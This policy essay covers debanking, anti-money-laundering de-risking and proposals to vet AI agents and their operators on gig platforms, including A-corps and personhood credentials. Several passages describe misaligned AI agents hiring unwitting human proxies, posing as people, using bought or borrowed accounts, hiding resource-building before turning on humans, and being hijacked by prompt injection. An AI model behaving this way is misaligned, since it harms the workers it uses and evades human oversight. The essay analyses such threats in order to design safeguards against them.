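When a government fines somebody or seizes property, it normally has to give notice, state its reasons and allow a hearing. A bank or platform can close an account without doing any of these, and it often won't say why. Anthony (2026) argues in *Understanding Debanking* that American law has in effect deputised banks as investigators. Regulators can fine a bank heavily for missing a criminal, but the bank loses little by reporting or dropping an innocent customer, so it has a strong incentive to be too strict.

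The customer has few legal remedies. Baker McKenzie's *There Is Nothing Wrong with the IRS Serving John Doe Summonses* (2024) describes how a federal appeals court rejected a due-process claim in the Coinbase case. The court said that gathering records from a third party is fact-finding and decides nobody's rights, so it does not trigger a right to due process. That reasoning makes sense for a tax inquiry that may come to nothing, but it is less convincing when a firm closes an account on suspicion, because the customer then suffers something close to a penalty without a hearing.

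Defenders of screening can reply that private firms have always chosen their customers. A gig platform would try to keep fraudsters out even if no law required it, and it knows its own users better than the police do. Anthony partly agrees. He objects to government pressure, and would repeal the Bank Secrecy Act but let banks choose their customers. He also opposes a bill that would force banks to accept lawful customers. The distinction between government pressure and a firm's own choice may matter little to a worker who has lost an account, and it is hard to draw when a regulator only "encourages" firms to screen.

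Lawmakers could solve part of the problem by requiring platforms to give reasons for refusals and hear appeals. This would cost money and give dishonest users some information about how to avoid detection. Those drawbacks seem acceptable because the check mostly affects honest people, but firms facing large fines for one mistake would still tend to refuse people when in doubt.

### Operation Choke Point and the spread of a tool

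The fourth objection is that checks rarely stay limited to their original purpose. Anthony describes American financial surveillance expanding from tax evasion to drugs, then terrorism, and lately fraud and immigration. It has also grown without new legislation. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports dates from 1945 and has never been adjusted for inflation. Anthony estimates that, if it had been, it would now be about $180,000. In 2025 the Treasury cut the threshold to $200 for some businesses near the Mexican border. One small firm estimated that it would go from filing nine reports a week to 50,000. Courts in Texas and California blocked the order, and the Treasury reissued it with a higher threshold and a larger area, home to 3.2 million people.

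Critics' most common example is Operation Choke Point, which the Justice Department began in 2013 to go after fraudulent businesses through the banks that handled their payments. In one early case, Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina paid $1.2 million in 2014 to settle claims that it had let a payment company take money from consumers' accounts for fraudulent lenders, despite clear warning signs. The approach appealed to prosecutors because such lenders could not collect without a bank.

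The campaign then spread to payday lenders in general, pawn shops, gun shops and state-licensed cannabis dispensaries, according to *Fair Access to Banking* (Anthony, 2025). The idea of "reputation risk" made this possible. Bank regulators normally look at whether a bank could lose money, but now they also asked whether a controversial customer might bring bad publicity, drive other customers away and so weaken the bank. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, named 30 types of business that might carry higher risk. Most were legal, including coin dealers, firework shops and tobacco shops. Regulators did not have to forbid banks to serve these businesses, because a bank could see that keeping them as customers would mean more scrutiny and expense.

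The FDIC withdrew its list in 2014, saying that banks had misunderstood it. In August 2017 the Justice Department told Congress that the operation was over and would not be repeated. In 2022 the FDIC began privately telling banks to pause cryptocurrency business, which critics call "Operation Choke Point 2.0".

Defenders of the original operation say that it was an ordinary fraud investigation and that critics blame it for decisions banks made themselves. Two official reviews in 2015 gave them some support. The Justice Department's internal watchdog found no professional misconduct by the lawyers involved. The FDIC's inspector general called the agency's part in the operation inconsequential, but also found that some staff had discouraged banks from working with payday lenders. Anthony's account comes from a critic and doesn't establish how many lawful businesses lost accounts because of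 the operation. But banks could read the list as a warning even if it wasn't meant as one, which is reason enough to worry about telling a platform to look out for "suspicious" tasks.

A supporter of screening could reasonably answer that Congress can write a narrow purpose into the law, forbid other uses and set an expiry date. The cloud proposals suggest that keeping the purpose narrow would take some discipline. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) shows that the draft American rule grew out of the 2021 order against hackers, but by 2024, before it took effect, it had also taken on chip controls and the tracking of powerful AI models.

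### When the suspect is a machine

Most of these arguments are about finding human criminals. With a misaligned AI, the suspected wrongdoer is software, and the person being checked is at most its helper, perhaps without knowing it.

American law already allows the police to search innocent people. A judge can issue a warrant if evidence is probably in a particular place, even if the owner has done nothing wrong. In the *Chatrie* case, Google handed over data on 18 people besides the defendant. But the police were investigating a robbery at a known time and address, which limited whose data they could ask for. A platform looking for AI proxies would usually have no crime to start from and no way to narrow the search, so it would have to check everyone indefinitely.

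The balance of interests also differs from that in an ordinary search, where part of the intrusion falls on somebody who may deserve it. Under current law, an AI system has no right to privacy and cannot go to prison, so all the intrusion falls on people, most of whom are doing ordinary work. Punishing an unwitting helper might not deter the system either, since it could hire someone else.

An AI agent is in one respect easier to search than a human suspect, because its instructions, messages and payments can all be logged. Its operator or developer may be able to read those logs without searching anyone's home or asking a worker for a passport. The logs can contain the operator's private information, so reading them can still intrude on privacy. Under the European test, however, a government that wanted to check every worker would first have to explain why examining the agent was not enough.

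## The case for checking AI agents and their operators instead of workers

An operator chooses to run an agent, gives it money and instructions, and can read its logs or switch it off. A worker who accepts a $25 errand from that agent can do none of this, and usually sees only one piece of the plan. Supporters of checking operators therefore argue that if somebody has to prove who they are, it should be the operator. They would check whoever posts the task and let workers sign up much as they do now.

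To check an agent's operator, a platform first has to connect the agent to that operator, which is harder than it sounds. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives a hypothetical example set in 2030, in which a user lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from other companies and send out a group of small open-source ones. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. The small models no longer exist. The name of the agent that approved the connection is in the log, but nobody admits to running it.

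Arbel and his co-authors want the law to solve two problems, which they call thin and thick identity. Thin identity means tying each of an AI system's actions to a human who can answer for it. Thick identity means telling AI agents apart, so that the law can penalise the right agent directly, for example by taking away its money. Checks for AI proxies mostly need thin identity.

### The A-corp

One proposal is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AI systems run. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued. Many American states let a company's owners stay off the public record, but an A-corp's owners would have to disclose their identities. Each A-corp would have a unique number, like a passport number.

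The owner would give an AI manager a secret digital key, and anything the manager signed with it would legally count as an act of the A-corp. The manager could issue tokens with narrower powers to other agents, such as permission to view network settings without changing them or to spend up to $100. Every action would carry a signature, so an investigator could trace a token back to the master key and then to the owner. The A-corp could not avoid blame by claiming that a subordinate agent had exceeded its orders, because the law would not recognise that agent as a separate party.

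By default, owners could lose only what they had put into the A-corp. Courts could hold an owner liable for more if the owner had given it too little money to cover its likely debts, mixed its funds with their own or used it to hide fraud. An owner who ordered a crime would have no protection. Arbel and colleagues defend limited liability by arguing that owners often can't prevent what an agent does, and that it would encourage people to register. But a careful owner with $500 in an A-corp might lose only $500 after a serious harm. Krook's strict-liability rules would put more pressure on users to supervise their agents.

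### Who would check the credential

Suppose an A-corp's agent is hiring somebody to photograph the inside of a shop. It sends the gig platform a job description signed with its key. The platform looks up the A-corp in a national registry, finds the matching public key and confirms the signature in a fraction of a second. Web browsers already make a similar check when they connect to a secure website. The registry could also list the agent's limits, such as a maximum of $10,000 or an expiry date, and the platform would reject any job outside them.

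Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough people would adopt credentials for AI agents voluntarily. A deceptive agent might present a false credential, and some platforms would prefer not to check so that they could claim ignorance. Arbel and colleagues would therefore legally require agents that do anything economically significant to register and show their credentials, and require the businesses and platforms that deal with them to verify those credentials. A platform that failed to check might share liability for any resulting harm. Unregistered agents could lose access to legitimate financial services, and presenting a fraudulent credential could be a crime.

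People acting for themselves would face no new checks. The operator would also keep some privacy, because the credential would identify the A-corp to the platform without naming its owner. Similarly, a shop confirms that a credit card is valid, but only the issuing bank knows whose it is, and the bank tells investigators when the law requires it.

Operators can have ordinary commercial reasons for wanting to stay anonymous. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), an economics paper on AI agents in markets, gives the example of Disney, which bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously so that sellers would not raise their prices.

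The proposal is unclear about how private the registry would be. It calls for a public registry that records ownership, and one passage describes A-corps as publicly tying AI actions to known humans. If anyone can use an A-corp's number to find its owner, the owner's name is hidden only from people who don't look it up. To work like a credit card, the registry would have to publish keys and limits but release owners' names only through a legal process. That restriction would matter to an operator who uses an agent to run errands while hiding from a stalker.

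### What an agent's credential can prove

The infrastructure for A-corps does not exist yet, but some of the technical parts do. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviewed about 80 sources on how to identify AI agents, including technical standards and regulations. It found that the most mature standards let a running program prove which program it is. OAuth, a common standard for giving apps access to an account, works fairly well when a person authorises a single agent. But no standard in production can prove who authorised an action when that agent delegates to a second agent and the second delegates to a third. In Google's system for introducing agents to each other, an agent publishes a card describing its skills and its operator, but the operator writes the card and no outside party confirms it.

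Businesses often lag behind the available technology for identifying agents. In an industry survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities, and 45.6% ran them on shared access keys. If several agents share a key, a platform that receives a harmful request may be able to trace it to a company but not to a particular agent.

A more basic weakness of credentials is that they can show who runs an agent but not what it will do. If an outsider hijacks an agent through prompt injection, its credential will still pass every check. One credential can also be copied to hundreds of instances of the same agent.

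In Krook's pyramid-scheme example, the misaligned agent worked from its user's account and had the user's permission to make money, so it could have shown a valid A-corp credential every time it hired someone. The credential would have helped investigators find the user afterwards, but it would not have stopped the scheme.

A limit on what the agent may do would have been more useful. If the registry had recorded that this agent could not set up companies without its owner's approval, the first job would have failed the check. But in the design Arbel and colleagues describe, the AI manager holds a key that lets it do anything the law permits, and it decides which limits to give other agents. Those limits would not restrain a misaligned manager. To restrain it, the owner would have to set some limits that the manager could not change, or approve risky tasks personally, as Mehta and Deshkumar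 recommend.

An A-corp could make a misaligned agent more capable by giving it legal access to money and contracts without a proxy. The agent might behave well for years while building up resources, then turn against people. Arbel and colleagues reply that such an agent would seek resources anyway, and that an A-corp would keep them where courts could see and seize them. They also think an agent with a lawful way to pursue its goals would have less reason to break the law.

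The first half of that reply is reasonable if somebody is monitoring the accounts. The second half works only for agents that expect to keep benefiting from the legal system, because an agent that needed only one harmful act to reach its goal would not care about losing its assets afterwards. The article lists catastrophic one-off harms among the objections it will address but does not answer them separately.

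Checks on operators can exclude people as well. Otsuka and colleagues describe employees whose agents do legitimate work but lack company credentials. When security systems block those agents, the employees move them to unofficial services that nobody monitors. Large firms have staff to manage credentials, but hobbyists and small organisations often don't, so a strict rule can favour operators with more resources instead of those who are more trustworthy. The third view would therefore shift some of the exclusion from workers to small operators. That is probably an improvement, since losing the use of an agent is usually less serious than losing an income, but it would still harm a one-person business that relies on an agent.

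### Proving that somebody is a person

A-corps deal with agents that identify themselves as agents. For people who want to show that they are not agents, *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that proves its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. An issuer would give each person at most one, and nobody, including the issuer, could use it to track the holder across websites.

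Suppose a woman called Nadia has left a violent partner. She wants to pay somebody to photograph a flat in another city without the platform knowing her name. She first gets a credential from an issuer, perhaps a state agency that offers one to everybody with a tax number. The agency checks that she has not already received one and puts the credential on her phone.

When a worker joins a gig platform, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The platform can confirm that she holds a valid credential and has not used it there before. It identifies her by a pseudonym that works only on that site. If she breaks the rules, the platform can suspend her, and she can't use the same credential to open another account there.

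Nadia could instead have an agent post the job through an A-corp. The table compares what each party would learn, assuming the registry keeps owners' names private and the platform tells workers what it has checked.

| Who | If Nadia posts with a personhood credential | If her agent posts with an A-corp credential |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer or registry | Who she is and that she has a credential, but not where she uses it | That she owns the A-corp, and which keys its agents use |
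| Platform | That one real person holds the account | The A-corp's number and what the agent may do |
| Worker | That a person posted the job | That an agent with a registered owner posted the job |
| Investigators | Her activity on that platform, but not her name from the credential | Her name, if they have legal authority to ask |

Paying by card could undo some of this for Nadia, because her card company knows who she is and investigators can ask it. Adler and colleagues point out that websites can still track people through their browsers. An A-corp has a similar weakness. Otsuka and colleagues observe that even when a proof hides everything in a credential, each check can leave a record of when it happened and who requested it. Over time, those records could show a great deal about what an operator's agents do.

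Parts of such a system already exist. The World Foundation scans people's irises to establish that each person is unique, then gives them an app they can use to prove it. Shahidi and colleagues think that systems like this can protect privacy but would need very wide adoption to make much difference. Some governments have restricted the project's data collection, though they later lifted some of the restrictions. The EU has required its members to provide digital identity wallets, which are meant for citizens rather than agents. A company called Indicio issues digital credentials that state what an agent is authorised to do.

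A person could also use a personhood credential to vouch for an agent. Adler and colleagues imagine a marketplace where AI assistants negotiate for their users. Each assistant shows that a real person vouches for it, without revealing who. If it causes harm and that person does nothing, the marketplace suspends the person's right to vouch for agents. The credential is cheaper and more private than an A-corp, but it would not help a victim who wanted to sue, because it doesn't identify anyone. It seems better suited to small errands than to work that could do serious damage.

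### Lighter checks for smaller risks

Some tasks need stricter checks than others. Arbel and colleagues suggest that a milder version of their law could cover only high-risk fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure, and activities such as driving, where an agent can injure strangers. They note that banks already have to know far more about their customers than coffee shops do. Otsuka and colleagues suggest research into systems that require strong credentials only when an agent is about to do something risky.

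It is hard to decide which jobs on a gig platform should trigger the fuller check. The cloud proposals use a threshold of computing power, but a price threshold would work poorly for gig jobs because a job's price is a poor guide to its danger. Some of the suspicious jobs on RentAHuman paid very little, so a check that began at $500 per job would miss them.

It would make more sense to add up each poster's jobs over time. An agent that posted forty $25 errands in a week would have spent $1,000, and the platform could then ask for more information. The platform could link the errands through an A-corp's number or a personhood pseudonym, without knowing the poster's name. It could also ask for a fuller check whenever a job involved something dangerous or required a worker to open accounts, however little the job paid.

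Posters could still divide their work between several platforms. Personhood credentials are designed to prevent those platforms from comparing records, so they would make this evasion harder to detect. A-corp numbers would make detection easier, but they would also let platforms build a fuller picture of an operator's activity.

Banks use lighter checks, called simplified due diligence, for customers who pose little risk. They ask these customers for less proof of identity or give them accounts with limited uses. In February 2025, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets international anti-money-laundering standards, announced a change to its standards that put more emphasis on proportionate checks and simplified measures. It noted that about 1.4 billion people had no bank account (FATF, 2025).

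FATF issued new guidance later that year. Its president, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, said that most people shut out of banking are not higher risk, and that cost or missing documents keep them out. FATF argues that bringing them in also helps fight crime, because it shrinks the informal economy where criminals can hide. It also revised its method for assessing countries so that assessors pay more attention to whether checks are proportionate to risk.

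The guidance includes several examples:

- In Sweden, banks can confirm an asylum seeker's identity online with the migration agency, so the person can open an account without the usual papers.
- In the Netherlands, the banking association describes low-, neutral- and high-risk situations involving countries on an EU high-risk list, and sets out what a bank should do in each. A connection to one of those countries does not automatically lead to the strictest treatment.
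- In Singapore, retail banks offer limited accounts to people they consider risky, including some who have committed serious financial crimes. The accounts cover basic needs, and the banks monitor them more closely.

These examples show that regulators can replace a refusal with a smaller service or a different kind of proof. FATF's announcement does not include the number of people who gained accounts as a result, so the examples are better evidence that lighter checks are workable than that such checks greatly reduce exclusion. The Singapore accounts are the most useful model for gig platforms. Instead of turning away a poster who has no credential, a platform could let them offer a few small, ordinary jobs and watch those jobs more closely.

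### Agents that pass as people

The main weakness of the third view is that a misaligned agent might not admit to being an agent. The A-corp law would require a platform to check the credentials of AI agents, but the platform would first have to know which posters were agents. Adler and colleagues explain that this is difficult because AI systems can solve the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, and can produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a driving licence. A platform that wanted to be sure would have to ask every poster for either an agent's credential or proof of being human. That would bring back a general check, despite the promise that people acting for themselves would face nothing new.

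Proponents' best answer is that checking posters would be a much smaller imposition than checking workers' identities. Posters would prove that they were people without giving the platform a name, and would normally do so once. On some platforms, the check would also affect fewer people. RentAHuman, for example, has had far fewer open jobs than sign-ups, so it probably has far fewer posters than registered workers. On a site where households hire cleaners, posters could easily outnumber workers.

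Another answer is to make proof of personhood voluntary. Adler and colleagues argue that trustworthy operators would want to verify their agents, which would make unverified agents look suspicious. This avoids a legal requirement, but it would put social pressure on people as well as agents. Workers might ignore jobs posted by someone who had no credential, perhaps for lack of identity papers. Adler and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest that services use the credentials for additional features and leave basic access open. A misaligned agent could then use the basic service too, which is tolerable only if that service is limited to small, ordinary jobs.

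Even a compulsory check would not stop an agent from using a real person's account. Shahidi and colleagues point out that a person can log in and then start an agent. Platforms can look for signs of this, such as an account active at all hours, but a careful agent could keep to normal hours. People can also lend or sell their accounts. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever one credential can open many accounts, where people pass the check and then hand the accounts to AI systems. An offer to buy a verified account has already appeared on RentAHuman.

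Adler and his co-authors propose limiting the number of accounts per credential and asking holders to prove themselves again from time to time. These measures work well against schemes that need thousands of fake people, such as flooding a website with reviews, but less well here, because an agent may need only one account to hire dozens of workers. Limiting how much one account can post before a fuller check would help, since the agent would have to persuade more people to lend it accounts. Each of those people would be an AI proxy too. The platform could suspend them, but it could not use their credentials to identify them if the credentials worked as intended.

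## What anti-money-laundering rules did to remittances, charities and banks in poor countries

A gig platform required to look for AI proxies would have to decide what to do with people who are probably honest but expensive to check. Banks have been making that decision for decades. In the 2010s, many of them stopped serving money-transfer firms, charities and smaller banks in poor countries, and critics blamed anti-money-laundering rules. Few people doubt that this happened, but researchers disagree about how far the rules caused it and how much harm it did.

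### Why a bank drops a customer it thinks is honest

Suppose a bank earns $20,000 a year in fees from a small firm that sends migrants' money home. Monitoring the firm costs $15,000 a year, which leaves a profit of $5,000. Most of that cost is staff time, which would be about the same for a bigger customer. Suppose also that regulators could fine the bank $100 million if it missed a criminal moving money through the firm.

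If the bank puts the chance of such a fine at 1 in 10,000 a year, its expected loss is $100 million ÷ 10,000, or $10,000. Keeping the customer therefore loses the bank $5,000 a year on average, even though it is 99.99% sure it won't be fined that year. It would break even if the chance were 1 in 20,000.

If a large company brings in $1 million a year, with the same monitoring cost and risk, the bank comes out $975,000 ahead. It therefore keeps the large customer and drops the small one, although both are equally likely to be involved in a crime.

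These figures are invented, but banks describe similar reasoning. Several told the GAO, the investigative arm of the US Congress, that they had closed money-transfer firms' accounts because of the cost of the checks they thought they needed to avoid fines.

The bank could raise its fees instead, and in the example an extra $5,000 a year would be enough. But *Drivers & Impacts of Derisking*, a study by Artingstall, Dove and colleagues (2016) for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, found that banks have no agreed way to measure the risk of financial crime, though they do have one for the risk that a borrower won't repay. If the true chance of a fine were 1 in 1,000, the bank would need an extra $95,000, so a bank that can't estimate that chance doesn't know how much to charge.

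The banks that Artingstall and colleagues interviewed insisted that they judged customers case by case. Many scored customers' risk partly by their line of business and the countries they dealt with, and closed or specially reviewed accounts that scored too high. High-scoring customers tended to be in the same business and deal with the same countries, so a whole group could lose its accounts even if the bank had no rule against that group. To keep one of these customers, a bank needed solid evidence that the customer was safer than its score suggested, which Artingstall and colleagues liken to proving a negative.

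Some large banks gave smaller banks lists of the types of customer they did not want to handle. The smaller banks sometimes turned those customers away too, because they feared losing their own access to the large banks.

### The Somali case

Migrants often send money through firms that collect cash, wire it abroad through a bank and pay it out through local agents. Somalia relies heavily on these firms. Oxfam's *As the cycle of crisis continues in Somalia* (2015) puts remittances to the country at $1.3 billion a year, or 25% to 45% of its GDP.

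In 2013 Barclays told more than 140 British remittance firms that it would close their accounts, according to *Unintended Consequences of Anti–Money Laundering Policies for Poor Countries*, a 2015 report by the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. These firms made up nearly 90% of its British money-transfer customers, and Barclays had been the last large bank in the country willing to serve such firms. Dahabshiil, the largest of the Somali firms, won a temporary injunction that November to keep its account open. Industry bodies said that many smaller firms closed, became agents of bigger ones or disguised what they did to keep a bank account.

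British rules required Barclays to have controls against financial crime, but not to abandon the sector. In 2015, FATF said that banks should manage such risks rather than simply avoid them.

In the United States, most of the money went through Merchants Bank of California, which specialised in money-transfer firms. In mid-2014 the bank announced that it would close many Somali-American firms' accounts on 31 July. Oxfam America's *Options for sending money to Somalia shrink as treasury department pressures banks* blames heavy pressure from the bank's examiners. The bank did not close all of them then, but it later set a new deadline of 6 February 2015, according to MPR News' *Cash transfers to Somalia threatened, again* (2015).

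The firms estimated that Merchants carried 60% to 80% of American remittances to Somalia. It was also the only bank that could take cash from branches across the United States and wire it abroad, according to *Remittances lifeline to Somalia shrinks 80 percent*, an article by Hartnett, an Oxfam press officer. The day after the deadline, all the Somali firms stopped service at most of their branches, and some shut down entirely. Most of the firms still had a local or state bank they could use for a while. Two weeks later, Oxfam America reported that many firms had closed and that some were moving money outside the banking system.

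Oxfam was campaigning for the people who relied on these transfers. The regulators had real grounds for concern about Merchants. Its federal supervisor had ordered it in June 2014 to improve its controls, and in 2017 the Treasury's financial-crime unit fined it $7 million for wilful failures, including poor checks on high-risk customers. Merchants could satisfy its supervisor by improving its checks or, more cheaply, by keeping fewer risky customers.

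It is much less clear how much money failed to reach Somalia. The 80% in the title of Hartnett's article was a forecast by leaders of money-transfer firms. Garowe Online's *Somalis panic as cash flow dries up after U.S. remittance lifeline cut* reported that traders who moved thousands of dollars at a time felt the shortage first. Families had more to lose. An elderly blind man in Hargeisa told Oxfam that his only income was $50 a month from a relative in the United States.

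The GAO later interviewed 12 American money-transfer firms that served Somalia, Haiti, Liberia or Nepal. All 12 had lost bank accounts in the previous ten years, and nine had turned to couriers or other ways of moving money outside banks. Treasury officials said they saw no evidence that remittances were falling. But the GAO found that the Treasury had no way to assess the effects of the closures, according to RegReport's *Treasury urged to look at shifting remittance flows* (2018). If couriers replaced bank transfers, most families may still have received their money while the authorities lost the record of it, which would undermine rules meant to help investigators follow money.

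Remittance prices offer some further evidence, though the data are not specific to Somalia. The Center for Global Development's *Are Anti–Money Laundering Policies Hurting Poor Countries?* (2015) reports that since 2009 the cost of sending money from G20 countries to "high-risk" countries had stayed almost flat, while the cost of sending it to less risky countries had fallen by slightly more than one percentage point. This fits the critics' account, but high-risk countries also differ in other ways that affect prices, such as how many firms compete there.

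The Somali firms were an extreme case. The World Bank surveyed money-transfer firms around the world in 2015, and 82 replied. *Policy Responses to De-risking* (Woodsome, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up report by the Center for Global Development, says that 28% of these firms had lost access to ordinary banking. Three-quarters of those had found a workaround, so about 7% of all the firms had no bank. Another 45% of firms said that their local agents, who serve poor and rural areas, had lost accounts. In the United States, Britain and Australia, between 55% and 82% of firms had lost at least one account in a year, though the Center warns that different response rates may have affected those figures.

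### Charities

Charities working abroad had similar trouble. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, FATF described non-profit organisations as "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists, though it had hardly any evidence for this. *Heat versus Light* (Nance, Tsingou and Kay, 2021), a review published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, recounts how charities campaigned against the phrase for years. FATF removed it in 2016 and told governments to assess each organisation's risk instead.

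The best data come from a nationally representative 2016 survey of American non-profits, overseen by the Charity & Security Network, which campaigns on the issue. Two-thirds of those with international accounts had trouble accessing financial services. The trouble was regular for 15% and occasional for another 31%. The most common complaints were delayed transfers (37%) and higher fees (33%), and 26% reported unusual or repeated requests for information. Small organisations had more trouble than large ones, and peacebuilding groups were the most likely to have accounts closed.

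Most of these charities therefore faced delays and extra expense, and a smaller number lost their accounts. HSBC closed the account of the Cordoba Foundation, a think tank that received British government money for work to prevent terrorism, and said only that the foundation fell outside its "risk appetite".

The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show whether a charity waits longer for a transfer than an ordinary business sending money to the same place. Nance and colleagues also note that Europe was the most common destination for delayed transfers, while the Middle East and North Africa made up only 10% of the countries that charities mentioned. They take this as a sign that AML rules may not be the main cause of the delays. The pattern is weak evidence either way, because American charities may send far more transfers to Europe. To account for that, the researchers would need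 to know what share of the transfers to each region were delayed.

At a workshop in 2018, after the official wording had changed, compliance staff from a large international bank complained that American examiners still asked banks for a list of the non-profits they served. One of the staff took this as a clear signal that non-profits were especially risky.

### Banks that lost their links abroad

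A small bank in Belize has no branch in New York, so it keeps an account with a larger bank that does business there. The larger bank, called a correspondent, makes and receives foreign payments for the small bank and its customers. If the correspondent closes the account, the small bank's customers may find it harder to trade or receive money from abroad.

The number of active correspondents fell by 22% worldwide between January 2011 and December 2019, according to records from SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for payments. It fell by 34% in Latin America and the Caribbean, and by 14% in North America. Caribbean countries lost direct links with a third of the countries they had been connected to, and Melanesian countries lost links with 40%.

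Over the same period, the number of payments rose by about 45% and their total value by about 22%, so the remaining correspondents were handling more business. But the value of payments fell for 78 of 228 jurisdictions.

Woodsome and colleagues found that no country had lost all access to international payments, but a few had serious problems. In Belize, only two of ten commercial banks still had a full-service correspondent bank. Every commercial bank in Liberia had lost at least one correspondent link. Sudan, which was under American sanctions, lost nearly half of its links between 2012 and 2015. Payments that still arrived may have passed through more banks, which could make them slower and more expensive.

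*Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) examines what happened to businesses in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey when their banks lost correspondents between 2011 and 2020. The researchers asked banks when they had lost correspondents, mapped the banks' branches, and compared exporters in towns where a bank had lost a correspondent to similar exporters in towns where no bank had. Their main sample had 23,751 firms in 706 towns and cities. Exports in the two groups had followed similar trends before the losses.

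Afterwards, firms in the affected towns were 5.2 percentage points less likely to keep exporting, according to *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024), a column by the researchers reprinted by IPP Media. Those that continued exported less. Firms made up only part of the loss by selling more at home, so their total revenue fell and they cut jobs. A newer version of the study by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, forthcoming in the *Review of Financial Studies*, also finds that small and medium-sized firms suffered most and that some firms closed.

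This is the strongest evidence that losing a correspondent does economic harm, but it is weaker evidence of why the correspondents left. The researchers attribute the losses mainly to stricter enforcement of financial-crime law, but the comparison between towns would give the same result if the banks had left for another reason.

### Countries on the grey list

FATF publishes a "grey list" of countries that have serious weaknesses in their AML systems and have promised to fix them. Listing does not ban payments to a country, but banks may respond by adding checks or leaving. Because FATF announces the list on known dates, researchers can compare payments before and after each announcement.

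*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used SWIFT records and found that grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. It found only limited evidence of an effect on trade.

A newer working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), found that FATF grey-listing reduced banking and capital inflows by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, a substantial effect. The paper covers 86 countries, 45 of which had been grey-listed. Lagarda and Verastegui used machine learning to choose which other economic influences to control for, and separately looked for a sudden drop at the moment of listing. Countries that left the list recovered only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows, perhaps because banks find it costly to rebuild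 a link once they have cut it.

These estimates are less certain than they look. Lagarda and Verastegui describe several earlier studies that found no consistent effect, and note that results in this field vary with which countries are chosen and how listing is defined. Their data also leave out money that moved to informal channels or cryptocurrency, so the true loss may be smaller.

*Clean Money, High Costs?* (Stebunovs, 2025), a Federal Reserve paper, examined the prices of $200 and $500 transfers between 2012 and 2023, using data from more than 100 countries. Strong anti-money-laundering enforcement was associated with lower prices for most countries and higher prices for very high-risk ones. Stebunovs thinks that enforcement makes payments safer for everyone but also stops firms from spreading the cost of risky customers across all the others. Money-transfer firms charged more where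 risk was higher, but banks, for which remittances are a sideline, did not. This is consistent with banks refusing risky business instead of charging more for it.

Lee, Fracassi and Roukny, in *No Country for Dirty Money?*, used the staggered timing of FATF's country evaluations to estimate the effect of stronger anti-money-laundering policies. Trade between pairs of countries fell by 4%, while foreign direct investment rose by 8%. Trade fell mostly in goods that criminals often use to launder money, so the rules may have been meant to stop some of the trade that was lost.

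### The case that AML rules get too much of the blame

*Heat versus Light* is the most thorough challenge to the critics. Nance and colleagues accept that de-risking happened and that some places suffered badly. They doubt that AML enforcement was the main cause and think the most dire predictions of economic damage did not come true.

The number of correspondent banking links was already falling in 2011. Newspapers and social media began to connect de-risking with money laundering only around 2014, after HSBC had agreed in 2012 to pay a record $1.9 billion. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) traces the decline in links to the financial crisis of 2007–08, after which banks had to hold more capital and began to concentrate on their most important markets. These changes made correspondent banking less attractive for reasons unrelated to crime.

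Nance and colleagues also think people misunderstand the fines. HSBC was punished for understaffing its compliance department, failing to review transactions that its own systems had flagged, and helping customers evade sanctions on Iran, not for one missed report. The IMF calculated that AML failings accounted for only 16% of what banks had paid for all kinds of misconduct, and most of the very large penalties concerned sanctions. HSBC's penalty was 0.07% of its assets, and its profits rose the next year.

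Their third argument is that banks disagree about why links were cut. In a World Bank survey published in 2015, nearly all large international banks named money-laundering concerns as a reason for cutting links, but few of the smaller banks that had lost those links agreed. Large banks have an interest in blaming regulation because they would like less of it. In a 2017 study by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors financial risks, banks gave changes in business strategy as the reason for 40% of terminations.

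| Who answered | How many blamed AML rules or related concerns |
|---|---|
| 24 large international banks (World Bank, 2015) | 95% |
| Banking authorities in 110 jurisdictions (World Bank, 2015) | 48% |
| 170 local and regional banks (World Bank, 2015) | 19% |
| Banks explaining why links ended (Financial Stability Board, 2017) | 20% of terminations, including sanctions |
| 91 local banks in 28 economies (Borchert and colleagues, 2019 survey) | 32% blamed stricter enforcement; 37% said business did not justify the cost of extra checks |

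Nance and colleagues also look for the predicted damage to remittances. The average cost of sending $200 fell from about 9.5% in 2009 to 7.2% at the end of 2017, and remittances grew faster between 2016 and 2020 than in nearly any other period since 1990. In Latin America and the Caribbean, which lost the most links, the cost rose between 2018 and 2019, but only from 5.9% to 6.2%, still below the world average.

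They conclude that governments should reform anti-money-laundering rules but should not expect this to end de-risking. They think different groups lost services for different reasons and need different remedies.

### How well that case holds up

The timing is good evidence that the big fines didn't start the decline, but they may have sped it up. In June 2014 American authorities fined the French bank BNP Paribas $8.9 billion for breaking sanctions, when the bank had set aside only $1.1 billion. Borchert and colleagues found that concentration in correspondent banking changed little from 2012 to 2014 and then rose steadily.

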